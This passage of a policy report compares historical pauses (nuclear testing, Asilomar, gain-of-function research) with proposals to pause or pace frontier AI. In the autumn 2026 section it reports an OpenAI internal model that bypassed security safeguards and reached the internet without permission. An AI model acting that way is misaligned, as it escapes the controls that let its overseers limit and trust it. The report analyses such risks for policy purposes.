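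It is also unclear which restrictions mattered. Dhanasekaran and colleagues compared 14 countries in Asia and Africa and found no correlation between how strict a country's rules were and how much flu spread within it. Limits on international travel may have done more, by preventing travellers from carrying the virus back to places where it had died out.

Vaccine makers have since dropped the lineage. In September 2023 a World Health Organization committee advised that a B/Yamagata component was "no longer warranted". The WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) lists three strains, none of them B/Yamagata, and the European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for 2026/2027 seasonal flu vaccine composition* also omits it. Laboratories still hold frozen samples, and Caini and colleagues suggest stricter safety rules for handling them, because an escape could start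 the virus spreading again in a population whose immunity to it is declining.

### Four conditions for a lasting effect

Cars and power stations were still there when the restrictions ended, and emissions rose again. Where an effect of the lockdowns did last, apart from the lost schooling, something else had changed before people went back to normal. There are four such changes in these cases, and a pause on frontier AI could in principle involve any of them:

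| Condition | In the lockdowns | What it might mean in an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Protection arrives in time | People had the vaccine before they met the virus | Better safety methods are in use before companies train stronger models |
| People learn something | Employers found that remote work was feasible | Governments find that they can check whether rivals are complying |
| Investment is sunk | Companies and staff had already paid for equipment | Inspectors and monitoring equipment are already in place |
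| A threshold is crossed | B/Yamagata probably became too rare to recover | Enough countries join an agreement that staying out becomes costly |

The loss of schooling lasted without any of the four conditions, just as the factory in the earlier example never makes up the output it missed during a plain halt. A pause on AI training could leave a similar gap, with every new model arriving later than it otherwise would have, even if nobody learned or built anything in the meantime. The four conditions matter for the stronger claim that a pause would change how things go afterwards.

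None of these conditions depends only on how long a halt lasts. Hong Kong delayed infection for longer than New Zealand needed to, but had a worse result. Employers learned most of what they needed to know about video calls within a few months. A longer halt gives more time to meet each condition, but someone still has to develop the vaccine and get it to the people who need it. Only the flu lineage disappeared without anyone trying, and that depended on it already being rare.

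These cases are also a biased sample, because this section includes only cases where something lasted. Many pandemic habits, such as disinfecting groceries, met at least one of the conditions and disappeared anyway. The conditions are more useful for working out what an AI pause would have to achieve than for predicting whether it would succeed.

Lasting effects can also work against the purpose of a pause. A company that kept buying chips during a training pause would also have sunk money into them, and would have a strong reason to use them as soon as the pause ended.

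## How earlier shocks and research moratoria ended

Recessions, oil shortages and agreements among scientists have also temporarily interrupted activities, and some of these interruptions ended decades ago. They can be compared with the lockdowns by asking whether something driving the activity had changed by the time the interruption ended.

### The financial crisis and the oil crises

Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by 1.4 per cent in 2009, during the financial crisis, then grew by 5.9 per cent in 2010, according to *Rapid growth in CO2 emissions after the 2008–2009 global financial crisis* (Peters, Marland, Le Quéré and colleagues, 2011). The 2010 figure was preliminary and was later lowered to 5.1 per cent, still well above the usual rate.

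Emissions growth resumed after the 2008–09 financial crisis, but by 2010 emissions were still below their pre-crisis path. They had been growing by 3.1 per cent a year since 2000, and two more years at that rate would have put them 6.3 per cent above their 2008 level. Preliminary figures showed them 4.4 per cent above it, about 2 per cent below the earlier path. Emissions in developed countries fell by 7.6 per cent and had recovered less than half of that by 2010. Emissions in developing countries kept growing, by 3.9 per cent in 2009 and 7.6 per cent in 2010.

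Peters and colleagues give three reasons for the rebound. Energy prices quickly fell again, so people had no lasting reason to use less energy. Governments spent heavily to restart their economies. And developing countries kept growing fast, as they had for the previous decade. The shock had left the underlying drivers in place, and government spending strengthened one of them.

Oil prices stayed high for years after the crises of 1973 and 1979, and countries made lasting changes to how they produced and used energy. They relied less on oil and more on natural gas, and emissions fell below their earlier path. European and Japanese carmakers turned to smaller, more efficient cars, and France built a fleet of nuclear power stations that kept running after oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s.

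The period of expensive oil differed from a recession in the incentives it created as well as in its length. Expensive oil was a reason to buy a smaller car or build a reactor. A recession leaves people with less money for either and no particular reason to want them. A ten-year recession might therefore have had much less lasting effect than ten years of expensive oil.

The world total also doesn't show what happened in individual countries. Of 45 rich or large economies, 28 had passed their peak in emissions by 2019, and 26 of those peaked just before or during an economic crisis. Some of this is nearly automatic, because if a country's emissions have almost stopped growing, any recession will push them down and make the year before it look like the peak. But in 17 of the 26, energy use per unit of output or carbon per unit of energy also fell faster after the crisis than before it. So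 a shock may speed up a change already under way, even if it rarely starts one.

### The oil shock of 2026

A newer shock, the war in Iran, effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, and raised oil prices worldwide. The Global Carbon Project projects that emissions from oil will fall by 1.9 per cent in 2026. Carbon Brief reports that they fell in every major region, with the largest drop, 4.6 per cent, in China. If oil emissions had stayed level, total fossil emissions would have risen by about 0.2 per cent instead of falling by 0.4 per cent.

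In Borenstein (2026), *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war*, Glen Peters, who led the work on the financial crisis, infers the cause of the drop in oil emissions partly from the shape of the curve. He says that if clean energy were the cause, emissions would rise slowly to a peak and then slowly decline, but they were rising and then dropped suddenly. He notes that people also hoped for a cleaner recovery after 2009 and 2020, but "we seem to go back to where we were before".

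The Global Carbon Project calls the fall in oil use "likely a short-term response". Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet about two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, which slows the rise in emissions but is not enough for a lasting decline. The International Energy Agency expects oil demand to rebound in 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID* (2026).

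Others think the shock is more like those of the 1970s. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute told Borenstein that "permanent shifts are happening", especially the switch to electric cars and trucks in Asia. McDermott's *The Iran war is driving clean energy development* reports that the war is pushing countries toward clean power, though not yet on the scale needed to address climate change. The shift began earlier in China. CREA's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) finds that the country is on track to add enough clean electricity this year to cover all its growth in demand.

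A shock can also strengthen what drives the activity it interrupts. Malte Meinshausen, a climate scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that oil producers outside the Gulf have made enormous windfall profits, which help them look for more oil. High prices in the 1970s had the same side effect, funding new fields in the North Sea and Alaska.

The strait was still effectively closed in November 2026, so this interruption has not ended. Figures from after oil is cheap again will show whether the fall lasts. Some of it should last if drivers have replaced petrol cars with electric ones by then, but it probably won't if they have only driven less.

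### Nuclear testing, from rush to halt to rush

The moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 is a closer comparison for a competitive technology than any recession. By the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were exploding bombs in the open air every year, and the fallout was frightening people around the world. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the other two did the same. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes "many hurried tests" in the seven months that followed.

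That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a country could test nuclear weapons in secret. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October 1958, and the moratorium began in November.

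The table shows the number of tests by the three powers, using figures from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The atmospheric column includes a few underwater tests.

| Year | Atmospheric | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 | 69 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 | 177 |
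| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 47 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 | 53 |

France had not joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and carried out three tests that year.

The talks stalled over inspections. The Americans wanted the right to visit the site of any suspicious tremor to tell a bomb from an earthquake, but the Soviets wanted a veto. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). New American data then wrongly suggested that underground tests were much harder to detect than the Geneva scientists had thought, which made agreement harder. In the spring of 1960 the two sides still came close to a deal on everything except small underground tests. They lost that chance after the Soviet Union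 shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May.

Military leaders on both sides wanted to resume nuclear testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the moratorium was delaying new weapons, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. A Soviet delegate later said that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep the advantage. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions. He waited until the following April to resume tests in the atmosphere.

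The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, or about one every two days. It almost certainly prepared for them during the moratorium. This is like compute overhang, except that bomb designs accumulated instead of chips.

From 1958 to 1962, the three powers carried out 362 tests. That is an average of 72 a year, even counting the two years with none, compared with 55 in 1957. The rush to test before the moratorium and the catching up afterwards more than made up for the halt. But the annual number had already more than doubled between 1955 and 1957, and the Berlin crisis would have encouraged testing anyway, so nobody can say how many tests there would have been without the moratorium.

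### Did the moratorium prepare the treaty?

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Their negotiators had agreed on the text after only ten days in Moscow. Khrushchev had opened the talks by refusing any inspections, even the two or three a year he had accepted earlier. A ban on underground tests seemed to require inspections, so the negotiators left it out of the treaty.

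The best argument that the 1958–61 moratorium on nuclear testing helped is that the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them underground, came out of the moratorium's talks. The United States first suggested a ban that left out underground tests in 1959, and the Geneva scientists had already established that tests in the other environments were easy to detect from far away. By 1963 negotiators on both sides also had years of practice and knew exactly which points the other would not concede.

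But the scientists met before the moratorium began, and the treaty came two years after it collapsed. The three governments negotiated through 1962 while testing more than ever, so they evidently did not need to stop testing to talk. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford attribute his change of mind to several events after the moratorium, including the Cuban missile crisis, which alarmed both leaders, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy. The Soviet quarrel with China was also getting worse.

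The table also shows that underground tests by the three powers rose from 15 in 1958 to 60 in 1962. Underground testing was already a working substitute when they gave up testing in the open air, and the American government began preparing larger underground tests in the same month that it signed the treaty.

The moratorium failed as a halt to testing and contributed something to the treaty, though probably not much. Neither the moratorium nor the treaty slowed the arms race, and Burr and Montford argue that the treaty even made weapons development easier by making underground testing routine. The treaty's lasting benefit was less fallout. Its three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere for good, although France and China, which did not sign, exploded 69 more bombs there, the last in 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty also slowed the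 spread of nuclear weapons because testing underground costs much more.

Two later moratoria on nuclear testing had different outcomes. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 while the United States continued. Soviet tests fell from 27 in 1984 to none in 1986, then rose to 23 in 1987. The Soviet Union stopped again in October 1991, and the United States followed a year later. Neither country had resumed testing by October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the halt has lasted more than three decades without a binding ban.

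The activity and the countries were the same in both cases, but by 1992 the Cold War was over. The comparison is close to a natural experiment on how underlying drivers affect whether a pause lasts, though not a clean one, because the United States had also carried out more than a thousand tests by then and had less to learn from the next. France fits the pattern less neatly. It stopped testing in April 1992 and resumed in 1995, but the rebound was temporary, and France gave up testing permanently after six final tests.

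### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria.

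Nobody counted the experiments that the 1974 request stopped. The request was voluntary and described types of work rather than particular grants. Only a small number of laboratories could have done the experiments at the time. According to the organisers, scientists generally complied.

The letter that called for the pause also called for an international meeting as the next step. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to its risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Others were biological and relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but researchers still had to breed these bacteria. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed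 guidelines in June 1976.

None of this weakened the reasons for doing the research. Interest in it grew, and within a few years companies were using it to make human insulin. Judged only by the amount of research, the pause failed completely, but it had a lasting effect on how scientists did the work. Similarly, nuclear testing continued after the atmospheric test ban, but fallout fell. For a dangerous technology, the driver that matters may be what makes each experiment dangerous rather than what makes people want to do it.

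Asilomar is weaker evidence that a pause reduces risk. Later experiments suggested that most recombinant DNA work was much safer than people had feared, and the NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s. The pause may have prevented very little harm. That doesn't make it a mistake, because nobody knew this in 1974. But its good reputation rests on how smoothly it ended, since no one can show that it prevented an accident.

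### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017 and again in 2025

The kind of gain-of-function research that worries people makes a virus more dangerous or better at spreading, usually to find out how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could pass through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted about a year.

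A US government pause followed in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air between mammals. It asked scientists who already had such funding to pause their work voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that this initially halted 21 projects and that the agency let ten resume before the pause ended.

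During the pause, officials commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and consulted an advisory board. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. A panel of experts would ask, among other things, whether the possible benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

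The pause produced a new institution, unlike the nuclear moratorium, but only a handful of projects went through its review in the first five years. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the framework for not making clear what counted as a project "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen. The framework also covered only research that the department funded.

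In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, more than the first pause had stopped. The deadline passed in September without a replacement.

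Two pauses in about a decade suggest that the review framework resolved little. The pandemic is part of the reason, because the possibility that it began with a laboratory accident made many people distrust the existing rules. But even after the 2014 pause, supporters who thought the research helped the world prepare for pandemics still disagreed with critics who thought it might cause one.

### What a handful of cases can show

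These cases fit the idea that activity returns unless a driver has changed, but they are weak evidence for it. Anyone who labels the oil crises today already knows how they ended, and can always find something that had changed when an activity failed to return. A proper test would have to name the driver before the outcome is known. For example, if someone labelled eight interruptions in advance, four with a changed driver and four without, and activity failed to return in exactly the first four, assigning those labels at random would match the outcomes only once in 70 tries. The driver can still be named in advance for the 2026 oil shock, and could be for an AI pause.

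The well-known examples of pauses are a biased sample, as were the examples of the lockdowns' lasting effects. People remember Asilomar because it had lasting results, and they have presumably forgotten other pauses that didn't. But they would also overlook a pause that quietly prevented an accident.

These cases can rule out some sweeping claims. The recombinant DNA pause ended in rules that scientists followed for years, so a temporary halt does not always leave things as they were. Negotiating during a halt does not reliably produce an agreement, as nearly three years of nuclear talks showed. The nuclear testing of 1961 and 1962 suggests that a halt can also make things worse for a while.

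These cases are harder to apply to AI because none of the halts stopped a product that companies were already selling. No firm had built a business on recombinant DNA in 1974, so researchers who stopped lost some time and perhaps a prize. AI companies have customers to keep, investors to repay and chips that lose value while they sit idle. Governments kept paying weapons laboratories throughout the test moratorium, but a private company has no guarantee of funding during a pause.

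The American government could stop 21 virus projects with an announcement because it was paying for them. It does not pay for most frontier training runs, so pausing those would require a law or the companies' consent. Inspection would also be a harder problem to avoid. Negotiators avoided it in 1963 by leaving underground tests out of the test ban, since governments could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from another continent. They can't detect training runs that way.

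The nuclear moratorium lasted 34 months. At its recent growth rate, training compute would increase about fifty-fold in that time. If companies kept buying chips throughout a pause, they could build up far more unused capacity than the Soviet Union had in 1961.

One difference makes an AI pause easier. Very few companies can train a frontier model, and they depend on chips from a few suppliers, whereas by the late 1970s laboratories all over the world could splice genes. Berg's group had to persuade an entire scientific field. For frontier AI, a few companies and two or three governments might be enough to begin with, although they also have the most to lose by stopping.

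## AI pauses: proposals, actual delays and estimates of the time gained

Proposals to pause AI development greatly outnumber actual pauses. No pause has covered the whole industry, and those at single companies have lasted weeks or months. Evidence about the effects of a pause therefore comes from these few short pauses and from computer models of the longer ones proposed.

### From a six-month letter to a draft treaty

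The best-known proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies. In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. It wanted laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

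No company paused training in response to the letter. In April Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but that was the company's own schedule. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it presented the finished model as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced a new AI company in July. No government imposed a moratorium either. Several leading companies did make voluntary safety promises to the White House that summer, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. The letter may have contributed to both, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

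*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI employees, asks for much less. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it requests only the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. This helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and why people who disagree about pauses could sign it. The signatories include Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever added that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

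A week later the AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to slow AI down. The simplest is the full pause described earlier, in which all compute goes to outside customers. The group regards this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

Compute quotas would let training continue on a small scale. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety work, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If it used that share to build stronger models, its rivals would get the results too.

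An age limit would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. A risk ceiling would let companies choose their own methods, provided that outside assessors judged the existential risk from their work to be below a set level, such as 1 per cent a month. That level would still allow a risk of about 11 per cent a year. The group thinks a risk ceiling would be ideal if it worked well, but it would take longer to prepare and depend on subjective judgements that a government could get wrong or abuse.

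The group hopes that domestic rules would grow into an international agreement. Its own version, *AI 2040: Plan A*, instead recommends that countries agree to control the pace of frontier AI development before any of them adopts serious domestic rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, told Lawfare that its earlier scenario, AI 2027, was a forecast rather than a recommendation.

Lifland would also accept Plan S, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Plan S would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the same order of magnitude as the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, according to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The United States and China would lead the coalition, inspectors would track AI chips, and the treaty would outlaw research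 that brings superintelligence closer. It would stay in force until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

Amodei's waiting period is much milder. It would last 60 to 90 days and apply only to significantly more capable new models, although a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

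Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This would be a pause, at least for the model concerned, because the halt would last until safety catches up, though Amodei doesn't call it one.

| Proposal | What stops | What ends it |
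|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months pass |
| Full stop | All improvement of frontier models | The government has rules under which training can resume |
| Compute quotas | Most research on capabilities | Regulators relax the quotas after measuring capabilities |
| Age limit | Use of recent models in AI research | Each model reaches the required age |
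| Risk ceiling | Work that assessors judge too dangerous | The company shows that the risk is low enough |
| Plan S | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | People know how to build it safely |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency decides |

Some of these proposals have become more concrete since the summer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a compute quota would work. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each job as capabilities research or not, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In one example, the rule cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

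In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on compute for AI R&D with rules that keep new models out of AI research for a time. They rate the cap as similarly good or slightly better and would prefer both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later.

### Why opponents object

Amodei writes that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

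Lifland shares the worry about China but does not think anyone is "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. Much of their disagreement depends on how long that research will take. The United States could perhaps slow down alone and keep its lead if a year or so of careful work would be enough, but if the work takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough and a slowdown needs China's agreement.

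People also disagree about how much the United States would lose by slowing down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. A slowdown could use up that lead, but the United States would still have its chips, which add more directly to research capacity as AI does more of the research. Parrack also considers how a slowdown could go badly. China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls on chips might not hold, or the United States might misjudge its position and fall behind.

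The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their output and stealing algorithms. That is plausible for companies that are behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects to pauses but not to pacing. He thinks that stopping and later resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, whereas pacing lets governments speed up or slow down as circumstances change. He compares it to "flattening the curve", the 2020 slogan for slowing infections so that hospitals could cope. Extra time is probably worth most in a critical period when models are strong enough to be dangerous or to help greatly with safety research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pausing and restarting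 before that period may not add time during it, and may even reduce it. Nobody knows in advance when the period will begin, so felipecalerof prefers limits that regulators can tighten or loosen.

This is a good argument against pausing far too early, but a weaker one against pausing now if the AI Futures Project is right about how soon AI will take over AI research.

Others distrust the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks was attacking Anthropic's support for AI regulation in general, not a proposal for a pause, but the charge also applies to pauses because today's leaders would stay in the lead if training stopped everywhere. Large companies can also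 afford auditors and evaluators more easily than new ones can.

The charge of self-interest is easier to make against mandatory licensed testing than against a waiting period for unusually capable models, which would mostly restrict the few companies that can build them, including Anthropic. In either case, a company that profits from warning about a danger may still be right about it.

Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to do this, which pushes others to race as well. Anthropic has at times sounded more open to a pause than Amodei does in his latest essay. Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic report that proposed, with strict conditions, a way for leading laboratories to slow or pause training together.

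### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

ChatGPT's suspension in Italy is the clearest example of an AI service being withdrawn and then restored. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train its models, and no system for keeping out young children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after publishing clearer privacy information, letting users object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check.

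Programmers in neighbouring countries could still use ChatGPT during Italy's ban, so economists could compare them with Italian programmers to estimate its effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. The data came from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Researchers also used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study China's lockdowns.

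Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, then recovered while the block was still in place. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, which hides a user's location. The simplest explanation is that output fell while people looked for a way around the block and recovered once they found one.

But two days is a short period, and a 50% fall seems very large for a tool that was four months old. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found more mixed effects. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The evidence that people evaded the ban is stronger than the evidence that it made programmers less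 productive.

Activity returned as the lockdown rules eased, but here it probably returned while the ban was still in force, because the ban covered only one country and the service was available in neighbouring ones. A national ban on training would face a similar problem if companies could rent chips abroad, although large training runs are harder to hide than chatbot use.

Italy's ban had a lasting effect, because OpenAI had to meet the authority's conditions before ChatGPT could return. But the ban only blocked access to ChatGPT, and there was no obvious way for that to slow OpenAI's work on new models in California.

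### OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. At the end of that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after disappointing results in alignment tests. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

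Customers therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a new model. The dates alone don't show how much the delay slowed OpenAI's research. The company may have spent the time fixing the shelved model, or it may have been working on the next one all along and skipped a version. No one outside the company knows when GPT-6.2 Astra would have appeared if OpenAI had released its predecessor on time.

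On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, six weeks or more later than planned. The company wants to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. No incident preceded the delay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), it applies to pre-training, not to all of Anthropic's research, and the company is moving technical staff to work on safeguards.

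Anthropic will also try out a 14-day version of the waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits that would change over time on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both companies say slowing down puts them at a disadvantage against competitors. Neither seems short of money, though. According to Ortutay, Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before it announced its delay.

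These cases are weak evidence of what a pause does. Each involves one company while its rivals carried on, and we can't observe how Anthropic would have progressed if it had started pre-training on time. Anthropic's delay has also barely begun, so it is too early to tell whether the company will catch up.

### What carries on during a pause

An AI pause may leave even more running than a lockdown did, depending on which activity it stops:

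| What stops | Chip building | Algorithm research | Rivals' work | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Continues | Continues, with the new model's help | Continues | Continues, though revenue may suffer |
| Pre-training at one company | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Use of new models in research, across one country | Continues | Continues with older models | Continues abroad | Probably continues |
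| Most research on capabilities, across one country | Continues | Much slower | Continues abroad | Depends on how long investors expect it to last |
| Large training runs and dangerous research, by treaty | Continues only under inspection | Largely stops | Continues in countries outside the treaty | Probably falls |

The last two entries under investment are guesses. Investors who expect a halt to end in six months have good reason to keep paying for data centres, because the chips will be valuable as soon as it ends. They will probably want far fewer chips if they expect the halt to last for decades. A short pause with a fixed end is therefore more likely to create a compute overhang than a long one without an end date, although the long one is harder to bring about.

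Orders for chips also respond slowly. According to Epoch AI, a customer can rent a moderate amount of computing power within days, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Companies must therefore have ordered most of the chips that arrive during a six-week delay long before it began.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, the laboratory resumes at its old rate and loses a week of progress for every week it paused. In the other, the level of progress that is possible keeps rising during the pause, and the laboratory soon catches up with it after resuming. The actual outcome is presumably between the two, and it will be closer to the second the more the activities in the table continue during the pause.

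### How fast the drivers are moving

The compute used in training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, as noted earlier. Epoch AI also estimated in early 2026 that the total capacity of the world's AI chips had doubled about every seven months since 2022. At that rate, capacity would grow by about 15 per cent during a six-week pause and about 80 per cent during a six-month pause, though any one company's capacity may grow faster or slower.

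Algorithms have improved too, though their rate of improvement is harder to measure. One study estimated that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.5 times a year. A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), tested the main innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding estimates for the innovations it had not tested.

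Most of the missing gain depended on scale. In particular, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a small advantage over older designs in small training runs and a very large one in large runs. So a halt to large runs might delay some of the benefit of new algorithms, even if researchers kept inventing them. That delayed benefit would then arrive all at once when large runs resumed.

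AI itself may now be the most important driver of AI progress to watch. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

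METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessment team found most informative. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI help alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is close to 2<sup>0.8</sup>, which is 80 per cent of a doubling when the contributions multiply.

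Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but researchers also need compute for their experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more compute to match. Tadepalli uses this formula:

*software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>*

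If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Someone who noticed only the extra labour would credit AI with the whole doubling.

A waiting period mainly reduces the AI labour available for research, because it forces companies to work with weaker models. A cap on research compute limits the experiments they can run, however good their models are. Tadepalli's estimate is a reason to prefer rules like the cap.

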